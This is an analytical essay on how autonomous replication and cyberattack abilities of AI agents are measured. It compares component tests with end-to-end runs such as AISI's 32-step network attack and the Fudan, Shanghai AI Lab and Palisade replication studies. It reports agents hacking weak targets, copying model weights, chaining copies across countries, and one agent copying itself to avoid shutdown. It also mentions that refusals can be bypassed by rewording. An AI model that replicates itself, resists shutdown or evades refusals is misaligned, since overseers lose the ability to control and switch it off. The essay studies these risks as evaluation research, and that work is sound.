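This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of parts and whole for replication, and success on the parts made the small models look more capable of the whole than they were. It is harder to judge by how much, because "many" of the steps is not all of them, and one missing step would stop the sequence even for an agent that could combine the others perfectly well. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, which carries a Reuters report, says that small models could complete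 "the many steps needed for replication". A reader could take this to mean that they had mastered every step and failed only at combining them. Zhou and Freeman's own wording supports a weaker claim, that combining the steps is one source of failure.

The stronger models completed the whole task, but The Straits Times reports that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps, which made the task easier. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* notes that the experiments did not show a rogue system spreading by itself across real household devices.

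Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. They add that small models that carry their own weights from device to device may be possible soon after that. The Straits Times reports this as a prediction that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. However, the forecast for that date is about capability measured in simplified tests, and it is an additional claim that models with that capability could replicate across real devices.

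The route also changes which parts matter. A model that spreads this way doesn't need to earn money, rent a server or pass a bank's identity check. It would probably spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days, but closing one account or data centre wouldn't stop it. A low score on AISI's test of identity checks would be good evidence against replication through a cloud provider, but almost none against replication through television boxes. Wijk had already mentioned hijacked computers in 2023, but a list of components built around paying for servers doesn't cover them.

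### A cyberattack in 32 steps

AISI has more detailed results on parts and wholes in cybersecurity. Its component tests are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These challenges test skills in isolation, but an attack on a real company requires dozens of steps in sequence. AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

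AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers both kinds of test. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish all 32 steps of the simulated attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

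Treating each of the 32 steps as an expert-level challenge with a 73% chance of success would predict an overall success rate of 0.73^32, which is about 0.004%, or one attempt in 24,000. The model succeeded in three out of ten. So few attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but even 7% is more than a thousand times the predicted rate.

The multiplication fails mainly because the challenges are not the steps of the attack. To finish 30% of the time, an agent needs to succeed at an average step about 96% of the time, so most of the steps must have been much easier for Mythos Preview than an expert-level challenge. It also had 100 million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) for each attempt, so it could try another approach if one failed. AISI found that models kept making progress as their token budgets grew, up to the largest budget it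 tested.

Component scores were also poor at distinguishing the models. UC Today, a trade publication, points out that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, but GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored in a similar range. When several models can do nearly all the tasks in a test, their scores can't differ by much. Yet a small difference in reliability that hardly shows on a short task may determine whether an agent completes a long one.

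The average number of steps can also mislead. Mythos Preview's ten attempts came to about 220 steps, and its three complete runs account for 96 of these. Its seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of the difference between the two models' averages comes from the three complete runs. Reporting only the averages would make Mythos Preview look better throughout the attack, when it may instead have found a way past one or two obstacles that usually stopped both models.

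Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The model got stuck in the sections with ordinary office computers, so the run gave little information about its skill at attacking operational technology, which the range was meant to test. A failed end-to-end run can be as hard to interpret as a component score, because everything after the obstacle goes untested.

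AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. That difference could easily be chance, since two equally good agents that each finish a little under half the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Going from no recorded success on Cooling Tower to three is more informative, though it doesn't show which ability improved.

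Both ranges are easier to attack than a real network. They have no defenders, they lack security tools that many companies use, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that the first Mythos Preview could attack at least small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but that these tests don't show how it would do against a well-defended one.

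### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which people, rather than agents, carried out the steps. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and their tasks together model how scientists produce a virus from genetic material. Some participants could use only the internet, and the rest could also use language models from mid-2025.

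Four of the 77 participants with access to language models (5.2%) completed the full sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial therefore gives no reason to think that the models helped with the full sequence, but it is too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues estimated that participants with a language model were about 1.4 times as likely as those without to succeed at a typical individual task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a considerable disadvantage and a large benefit.

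Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* describes what appears to be the same trial as showing better performance on individual tasks but no meaningful improvement in the full workflow. The contrast between parts and whole is less certain than this suggests, because the true effect on each task could have been zero, in which case there is no contrast to explain.

Suppose the estimate of 1.4 is correct and a sequence has three tasks. If success at each task were independent of the others, the advantage would multiply to about 2.7, raising a success rate of 6.6% to 18%. If the same few skilful people succeeded at everything, with or without help, the advantage on the whole might be only about 1.4, raising the rate to 9%. In a group of 77, about 14 people would finish in the first case and seven in the second. The four who did finish fit the second assumption fairly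 well and the first badly. The uncertainty also multiplies, so over three independent tasks an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 becomes one from 0.4 to 18. Even a carefully measured effect on the parts can therefore leave the effect on the whole almost completely uncertain.

Olvera explains the general difficulty with a sequence of seven steps. Someone with a 50% chance of success at each step completes all seven less than 1% of the time. Help with a few steps changes this very little if the others stay as hard. If a language model made three of the steps certain, the chance of completing all seven would rise eightfold, but only to about 6%.

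Language models clearly do help with one of the parts, writing a plan. AISI's Trends Report describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people using a language model as for people using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This doesn't conflict with the result from Hong and colleagues, who studied different people doing different tasks. But anyone who treated the ability to write a good protocol as a measure of the ability to carry it out would have expected a much better result from the trial.

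### Errors that lead to more errors

The simplest explanation for failure on long tasks is that an agent has more opportunities to go wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord worked this out in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), using METR's results on software and research tasks of different lengths. He found that a constant rate of failure explained them well. If an agent has an equal chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a person, then its success rate falls by half each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount h:

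chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task, and h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes.

Ord suggests that longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task. If this were true of all tasks, an evaluator could measure an agent's half-life on short tasks and calculate its chances on long ones. Ord leaves open whether the pattern holds for other sets of tasks. He also notes that people's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would imply, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

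AISI's 32-step attack provides a rough check. If an agent is equally likely to fail at every step it attempts, it is more likely to stop at an early step than at a late one, because it must pass the early steps to reach the late ones. Its failed runs should therefore stop before the halfway point on average, whatever the failure rate. For an agent that finishes 30% of the time, they should stop after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, and Opus 4.6's ten failed runs averaged 16. This suggests that the later steps were harder than the early ones, as the late stages were in AISI's replication tests.

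The check has obvious weaknesses. It involves only 17 runs and assumes the agents completed the steps in order. Ord's failure rate is also per minute of human time, so if the late steps take people longer, his model would predict more failures there. An agent that can use millions of tokens on a second attempt also doesn't fail at its first error. Still, an evaluator who assumed every step was equally difficult would have misjudged where these runs stopped.

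Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the failure rate stays constant when the steps are equally difficult in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The instructions supplied all the knowledge and planning the models needed, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

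Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy at each step also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues varied the number of mistakes in the record of earlier turns and measured the model's accuracy at the next step. Models made more mistakes when the record already contained mistakes. The record's length caused some of the decline, but not this difference, because the records were the same length.

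Each component test starts with no earlier mistakes in the agent's record, which is a serious problem for anyone who combines component scores. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time from such a start may do noticeably worse after its first mistake, and multiplying its success rates would then overstate its chance of finishing the whole task.

Making the models larger didn't stop earlier errors from leading to more errors, but letting them reason at length before each answer largely did. Most frontier models now reason this way, so they may have this problem less than the models of 2023 did. The experiment also used a very artificial task, in which the models kept a running total and didn't get the error messages that an agent setting up a server would.

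The results on model size resemble what Zhou and Freeman found with small and large models on household devices. Small models could do many of the steps but failed at the full sequence, while stronger models could do both. Sinha and colleagues show that a difference in reliable execution would be enough to produce this pattern, even if the small models knew exactly what to do. That may not be the explanation in Anthropic's study, because those models also had to decide what to do next.

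### Recovery, planning and hand-offs

An agent that notices its mistakes can do much better than its error rate suggests. Suppose it has to complete 32 steps, its errors are independent, and any error it doesn't correct ends the run. If it succeeds at a step with probability p and corrects a fraction r of its errors, its effective success rate per step is

p + (1 − p)r

The table shows what happens without any correction and when the agent corrects 80% of its errors.

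| Success rate per step | Average steps completed without correction | Completes all 32 without correction | Completes all 32 with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 3% | 52% |
| 0.95 | 15 | 19% | 72% |
| 0.98 | 23 | 52% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 27 | 72% | 94% |

An agent with a success rate of 0.90 that can correct most of its errors does as well as one with a rate of 0.98 that can't correct any. A component test measures some of the ability to correct errors if the agent has time to fix its work before the evaluator marks it. But some errors appear only later. For example, a rented server may turn out to have too little memory for the model. To recover, the agent has to trace the problem to the earlier stage, go back, and have enough money left to rent another server. A test that ends when the agent has rented the first server can't show whether it would recover.

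The table also shows that component scores might give little warning of a large change in overall success. When the success rate per step rises from 0.95 to 0.98, the chance of finishing without any correction rises from 19% to 52%. An evaluator who tests each step ten times would have trouble telling the two agents apart. The weaker agent gets ten out of ten on a given step about 60% of the time and the stronger agent about 82% of the time, so both could appear to have mastered most of the steps.

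In a component test, the evaluator also does much of the planning for the agent, such as deciding that the next step is to install the model and describing that task. In a full run, nobody tells the agent that it is ready for the next stage or that it has forgotten something. AISI's biology tests show how much such help can matter within a single part. In the easy version of one task, the evaluators gave the model the keys it needed to look up DNA sequences in a database. In the hard version, the model had to work out which sequences it needed and how to find them.

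By 2025 models could do the hard version as well, but they still struggled to design a complete plasmid, a small circle of DNA used in genetic engineering, partly because they failed to put the sequences in the correct order. Tests of retrieval can't detect this failure, because an agent can retrieve every sequence perfectly and still put them in the wrong order. Joining the results of one stage to the next is a separate ability and belongs on the list of components. But an evaluator who tests one join still has to assume that the agent will handle the others equally well.

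Some joins between the stages of replication are probably harder than others. When an agent has rented a server, passing the address and password to the stage where it installs a model is easy to do and to check. Deciding when to stop earning money and start buying computing power is harder, because it depends on prices, how soon the next bill is due and how likely the current server is to disappear. METR's fourth ability, recognising that a strategy is failing, consists mostly of decisions like this, which may be why METR's pilot had no separate task for it.

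### Which way the parts mislead

Low scores on the parts are the most dependable evidence about the whole. Another of AISI's cyber ranges had nine hidden flags, and in 2025 models rarely captured the second or third even when AISI tested each flag in isolation. Those results alone were enough to conclude that the models would seldom finish the range. This inference holds if the part is necessary and the evaluator has elicited the agent's best performance. For replication, the first condition is more doubtful than the second, because Anthropic's route avoids several of the parts that AISI tested.

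Reading an average score on the parts as the chance of completing the whole usually makes success look closer than it is. The average gives credit for stages the agent has already mastered and leaves out the steps that connect them. For the same reason, a rising average can't show how soon an agent will complete the sequence. AISI's trend from 5% to 60% is good evidence that models were getting better at things a replicating system might do, but it doesn't show that they were most of the way to autonomous replication.

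Multiplying the scores corrects this mistake but can introduce a larger one in the other direction. It treats every failure as final and assumes that the tests are as hard as the steps they stand for. If the evaluator has chosen hard tests and the agent can easily retry, the product may make a task look impossible for an agent that already completes it fairly often. This error is more dangerous for a developer who wants to know whether a model is safe, because it gives false reassurance.

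Component tests seem better at predicting the order in which models improve than the date at which a model will succeed. Models that can't do the steps don't complete the sequence, and among those that can, the more reliable ones tend to get further. But a model can go from rarely finishing to often finishing because of improvements too small for most component tests to detect, or because it gets past a single obstacle. Evaluators who want to notice that change need to run the whole sequence regularly, including with agents they expect to fail, and record where each run stopped and whether the agent had recovered from any earlier problems.

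## Why have studies of self-replication reached opposite verdicts?

Several research groups have given agents the whole task of replicating, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. A year later, AISI still thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", as quoted in Transformer.

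An evaluator who tests the whole task still needs a theory, because she has to decide what the "self" is, what counts as a copy of it, how much help an autonomous system may have, and which features of the real world to include in the test.

Even the "self" in self-replication is hard to define. In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that reproduces using a description of itself, a constructor that interprets the description and a copier that duplicates it. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, describes this scheme and notes that identity remains an open problem for such machines. An agent's weights are like the description, since they do nothing until other software loads and runs them. Evaluators therefore require a running copy, but they disagree about what it must contain.

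### Copies made on request

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested two agents built on Llama and Qwen models with about 70 billion parameters. They told each agent to replicate itself "as a running instance on the local device", and counted a trial as a success if a separate copy with the same functions was running at the end. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five. The team ran these trials on a single isolated machine for safety, after an early success with two networked computers, so each copy ran on the same computer as the original.

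The team followed this in March 2025 with a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), which reported that 11 of 32 agents could replicate. By their working definition, an agent must autonomously create a running, separate copy of itself with the same functions "on a target device which it has access to". The agent therefore starts with access to the computer, whereas METR's definition requires the agent to obtain one.

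Each agent ran in a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves much like a separate computer. It had tools for running commands, reading messages from programs and declaring the task finished. Its instructions included a passkey, which it could present to receive a second container with its own GPU, the kind of chip that runs large models. The agent then had to transfer its weights and scaffold, notice and install some missing software, and start both the model and the agent program without step-by-step guidance. Finally, a tester sent the copy a greeting to see whether it replied.

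The figure of 11 out of 32 is correct. It appears in the abstract, introduction and main results, and the paper lists 32 models from nine families. Some passages instead mention thirty models from eight families, and nine successes. These lower figures are probably left over from an earlier draft, since removing the two DeepSeek models, which came out in January 2025, would leave thirty models from eight families.

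Here, "able to replicate" means that an agent succeeded at least once in ten trials. Agents built on Mistral Large and on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded seven times. But an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten trials, so being among the 11 is weak evidence of reliability.

Pan and colleagues also require that the copy keep running if the original stops. They distinguish between separate processes, separate software and separate hardware. The two containers had different GPUs but shared one physical server, so unplugging it would have stopped both. They defend supplying the computer by arguing that many threat models treat getting resources and replicating as different abilities, and that users may give agents access to other machines anyway.

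Whether these agents crossed a red line depends on how the line is defined. Pan and colleagues cite a consensus statement by Yoshua Bengio and other scientists that no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In the main trials, a person had asked for the copy and supplied a computer for it. An agent that can copy itself on request presumably has the skill to do so unasked, but it might not have the login credentials it needs. OpenAI's framework at the time described a much more demanding ability, to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. An agent could pass Fudan's test every time and still be far from having that ability.

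### Copies nobody asked for

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai AI Laboratory removed the instruction to replicate in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. They put agents in charge of a service on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines and can start extra instances of them. In the first setting, the agent had to keep the service healthy as requests increased. In the second, it had to keep the service available while an automated process kept removing instances. The researchers ran each setting ten times per model and counted how often an agent started more instances than the task needed.

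When the threat was heavy traffic, agents using Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both replicated in every trial. Claude never started more instances than it needed and Qwen always did, so their risk scores were 0.05 and 1.00. When the threat was removal, Claude's score rose to 0.95 and Qwen's fell to zero. Which model appears more dangerous therefore depends on the threat being tested.

Some of this reversal may come from what the researchers counted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run from the second setting in which the Qwen agent repeatedly raised its number of instances to nine while the automated process removed them. Qwen's recorded overuse is still zero, so the count apparently left these instances out.

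Zhang and colleagues' definition of self-replication is also stricter than their test. It requires copying the weights, the code and the software environment to other machines, but Claude's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers throughout, and each new "replica" was another instance of a program that sent requests to those servers. By that definition, Claude's replication score should have been zero instead of 100%. Pan and colleagues had mostly left models hosted this way out of their own study because a company that switches off its server stops the original and the copy together.

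### Breaking in first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), the research group Palisade Research required the agent to break into the computer that would host the copy, a step that Fudan's test had left out. The paper defines the ability to self-replicate as a model's ability to hack a target, copy its own weights and scaffold onto it, and get the model to run there. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests.

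The targets were deliberately weak. Each ran a web application with one simple security flaw and none of the usual defences, on a machine with enough GPU memory to run the model. The prompt specified which machine to attack, but the agent had to find the flaw and plan the transfer without human help.

| Agent's model | Model it installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
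| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The widely reported rise from 6% to 81% compares Opus 4, released in May 2025, with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The difference is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. It came from agents getting much better at moving and starting a large model, not from better hacking. Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it failed to transfer the weights in 28 of them. Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of its 36 counted runs. Breaking in was too easy in this test to show whether the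 agents had also become better at it.

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B look equally capable when refusals are excluded, each with a 33% success rate. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate falls to 15% and Qwen's to 27%. The 33% figure is more relevant for Qwen because anyone can retrain an open model to comply. A criminal using GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's interface can't do this, but might avoid a refusal by rewording the request.

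Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread through the United States and Finland to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In repeated tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9% of the time at the second target and 6% at the third. Each of these tests started from a working copy, so the rates are for single steps, not whole chains.

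### When the copy is a different model

None of the models behind the rise from 6% to 81% copied itself. Claude's weights are on Anthropic's servers, where the agent can't reach them, so it installed Qwen instead. The highest success rate for a model that installed its own weights was 33%.

METR's pilot had used GPT-J as a substitute in a similar way, but treated installing it as one component of replication. OpenAI was stricter about substitutes in its tests of its o1 models. According to Pan and colleagues, it did not pass runs in which the agent installed an easier model than the one named in the task.

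Pan and colleagues also require the copy to have the same functions as the original, which would disqualify Claude's runs because Claude installed Qwen instead of itself. One of their reasons is that an ordinary open model, once installed, can't go on to replicate. This reason doesn't apply to Palisade's test, because Claude installed Qwen with a scaffold, and Qwen with such a scaffold can sometimes copy itself.

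It would probably spread much more slowly, however. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a simulator in which Palisade assumed an unlimited supply of targets, and Opus produced 13,000 replicas in 12 hours. Palisade presents this as an upper limit. The figure is close to what you get if every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time. The population then grows by a factor of 1.81 in each of 16 rounds:

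1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,000

But if Opus installs Qwen, only the original agent succeeds 81% of the time. Suppose each Qwen copy succeeds 19% of the time, as Qwen3.5-122B did at the first target. The expected number of copies after 16 rounds is then

0.81 × (1.19¹⁶ − 1) / 0.19 ≈ 65

The number of replicas therefore depends heavily on whether the copy is as capable as the original. Air and colleagues give a better reason for testing Claude: to estimate what open models will be able to do as they approach the abilities of current frontier models. The 81% is useful for this, but a future open model of similar ability might be much larger than Qwen and harder to move.

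Even when an agent installs the right weights, it may be unclear whether it has copied itself. In some runs the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from a public website instead of transferring them from its own machine. If Qwen does this, it creates a working copy of itself, although the weights never left the machine it was running on. A developer who watched only for large files leaving its computers would miss it.

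### One agent under eight definitions

Two other recent studies use "self-replication" in still other senses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, driven by a language model, that spreads through an isolated virtual network. It replicates when it puts its code on a new machine, installs the software it needs and starts an independent copy. Single attacks often failed, but the copies could keep attacking difficult targets until one succeeded. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes server software that rents new machines on a commercial market, guided by economic settings that each copy inherits. Its research question is whether the network can survive and grow after a person starts the first server.

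Suppose a company runs an agent on an open model. An engineer asks the agent to copy itself to a second rented server and gives it the password. The agent transfers its weights and scaffold, installs the missing software and starts the copy, which replies to a greeting. The agent doesn't earn any money or break into any systems. At the end of the month nobody pays for the second server, so the provider switches it off.

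| Definition | What the agent copies | Who supplies the resources | Money and persistence | Setting of the tests | Did the imagined agent replicate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | Its own weights and scaffold | The agent | Must earn money and adapt to failure | Separate tasks, mostly with accounts supplied | No |
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Its own weights and scaffold | The evaluators | Neither, beyond a copy that stays running | One isolated computer | Yes |
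| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Its own weights and scaffold | The evaluators | Neither, beyond a copy that outlives the original | Two containers on one server | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Weights, code and software environment | The evaluators | Neither | A Kubernetes cluster with realistic tasks | Yes |
| AISI, 2025 | The model, unprompted, in copies that can replicate across the internet | The model | Tests cover getting money and keeping access | Simplified separate tasks | No |
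| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Its own weights and scaffold | The agent, by hacking | Neither | Weak targets named in advance | No |
| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026 | Its code, with the software it needs | The worm, by hacking | Neither | An isolated virtual network | No |
| *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, 2026 | Server software and economic settings | The software, by renting | Both | A replica of the Bitcoin network and a server market | No |

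The agent's behaviour is the same in every row, but the reasons for the five negative verdicts have little in common. It fails METR's definition because it can't support itself, and AISI's because an engineer told it to make the copy. It fails Palisade's because it had permission to use the server, which seems an odd reason to deny that something copied itself. Air and colleagues are less strict elsewhere in their paper, where they describe Fudan's result as self-replication even though those agents didn't hack anything.

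The three positive verdicts also differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues would accept the copy as a replica but wouldn't consider the agent risky for making it, because the agent made exactly as many copies as the engineer wanted.

### Do the studies disagree about facts?

Stating each verdict's conditions removes most of the contradiction. Eleven of 32 agents could copy themselves to a container that the evaluators provided and still be unlikely to spread across the internet unnoticed. On this reading, Fudan and AISI could both be right, because they measured different constructs under the same name.

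The same is true of some reactions to Palisade's study. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, on the trend. He says we are "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. It also quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, on present networks. He compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects less alarming results on a company network with moderate monitoring.

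How much it matters that an agent was told to replicate also depends on the threat model. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents than about agents acting on their own. A criminal would tell the agent to copy itself, so the instructions in the Fudan and Palisade studies are realistic for this threat. But a test that includes such instructions can't show whether a rogue agent would try to replicate. Pan and colleagues did ask one agent to keep a system running through an upgrade that would shut it down, and the agent copied itself to another machine. They count this as replication without explicit instruction, but a request to keep running comes close to an instruction to replicate.

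Part of the disagreement is about facts as well as definitions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models failed many tasks related to replication, such as installing a small open model. Pan and colleagues suspect that the developers' scaffolds didn't bring out the models' full abilities, since weaker models succeeded with Fudan's scaffold. They admit they couldn't confirm this because the developers had published too little about their scaffolds and tasks. A developer could settle much of the question by running Fudan's test on its own model, with the model's own weights, in a sealed environment.

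More data could also show how far Palisade's result carries over to real networks. Researchers could measure how quickly success rates fall as they add monitoring and ordinary defences to the targets. They could estimate how many computers on the internet are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the models. Air and colleagues think finding such computers is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world, and they didn't test it at scale. Researchers could also repeat the four-machine chain many times to see how often the copies fail to continue it.

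Evaluators have to choose whether a copy made on request counts as autonomous, and whether Claude replicates when it installs Qwen, because no experiment can decide either question. The choice depends on what they want to prevent. If they fear that nobody could switch off every copy, the Fudan containers are a weak example, because unplugging one server would stop them all. The extra instances of Claude on Kubernetes are also a weak example, since Anthropic could cut them off together. A copy of Qwen that Claude had installed on someone else's computer would be more worrying, because it would keep running even if Anthropic shut down Claude.

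## What evidence from outside the theory could validate the construct?

Evaluators of autonomous replication have no *criterion*, which is what psychologists call an outcome that test scores can be checked against. An employer who hires people using a puzzle test can later compare their scores with their job performance, but nobody has a list of models that went on to replicate in the world. A tester can also defend a test by showing that its tasks fairly sample an agreed set, such as the words on a school's spelling list, but evaluators don't agree on such a set for replication. According to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), a tester who has neither a criterion nor an agreed set has to check whether the scores behave as they should if they measured the construct.

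### Meaning from a network of relations

Cronbach and Meehl use an invented case to show how further results can help decide between two interpretations of a test. In their example, scores on a questionnaire have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety or how much students care about academic success. The scores also rise with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and with how badly the students think after electric shocks. They have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which makes concern for academic success a poor explanation.

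A set of relations like this is a *nomological network*. It can link observations to each other, constructs to observations, or constructs to other constructs. The links can be strict laws or statistical tendencies, but some must involve observations. On this account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so researchers learn what anxiety is by adding links and making the existing ones more precise.

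A network can support a test even when no single result would make sense as the criterion. Researchers built one scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters in Minnesota who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters, and professional actors also scored high. Neither accidental shootings nor acting could define the trait, but according to Cronbach and Meehl, clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted both results, which is some evidence that they understood what it measures. A replication suite built around renting cloud servers would gain comparable support if it correctly predicted which agents could keep copies running on household devices.

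But the network is itself a theory. If two tests of the same construct don't correlate as expected, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct. People also have to accept roughly the same network before they can accept the same validation. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean openly attacking people and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness could convince the other that it doesn't. Evaluators who expect rogue systems to rent servers could likewise disagree with those who expect them to hijack computers about whether a test measures autonomous replication.

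This is a weaker kind of dependence than circularity, because the predictions can fail. Cronbach and Meehl insist that a tester can't maintain her claim if the predictions fail repeatedly. But the method takes a lot of work, and psychologists have mostly not done it. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have used networks to quantify construct validity, and that nobody therefore knows how valid many popular measures are.

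### Does the ability have to exist?

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They wanted researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores instead of how it relates to other attributes.

This advice is easy to apply to a component such as installing software. An evaluator can read the log of a successful run to see whether the agent worked out which library was missing or typed commands it had memorised in training. She can then change the software so that those commands no longer work. If the agent now fails, the original task mostly tested memory.

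The causal account fits METR's ARA badly, because ARA is a composite of abilities and not a separate attribute that could cause the scores on its parts. A strict causal theorist could accept that the test of each ability is valid and still deny that the suite as a whole measures anything.

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the causal account demands too much for language models in general. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study models' internals have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. A causal theorist could refuse to talk about model capabilities at all, but Freiesleben thinks this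 would be too restrictive, because people find such talk useful for predicting what models do.

He also prefers networks to accounts of validity that focus on how people use scores, because those accounts do little to clarify what a construct means. Networks should be easier to build for models than for people. Psychologists can rarely give the same participants tests of many different constructs, but running another benchmark on the same model is easy. That advantage is smaller for replication, where a single run may require hours of supervision and a rented machine large enough to hold the weights.

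Borsboom and colleagues objected to networks because "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that any real causes behind a construct should produce systematic correlations, so finding these correlations is at least a necessary condition. Even if there are no such causes, he thinks the correlations partly justify describing models with the vocabulary of human psychology.

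This reply doesn't answer the objection, because a necessary condition doesn't tell an evaluator which cause she has found. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so if she gave a replication suite and a sonnet-writing test to every model released since 2023, the scores would probably correlate. To show that the suite depends on anything more specific than general capability, she needs to compare models that differ in the relevant ability but not in much else, or change that ability deliberately.

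Freiesleben concedes that when the network and the scores don't match, the test, the theory or both may be wrong. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark designers have only begun to develop good methods of validation. This seems reasonable when the construct is reasoning, since psychologists have spent decades on the theory. But it is risky for replication, because threat models are at least as new as the tests, and an evaluator who always blames the test never has to revise her threat model.

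### A small network for replication

An evaluator could start with four predictions, each of which might turn out to be false:

| Prediction | How to test it | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Two suites from separate teams put agents in a similar order | Run both suites on the same agents | One suite is poor, or the teams mean different things by replication |
| Suite scores predict success in closed end-to-end tests better than general benchmarks alone | Compare agents with similar general scores | The suite adds nothing to a general test |
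| Training that raises component scores also raises end-to-end success | Train some agents on the components and leave others as they were | The training only improved test-taking |
| Scores stay about the same when a developer trains a model to refuse less | Compare the two versions, leaving out refused runs | The suite partly measures willingness |

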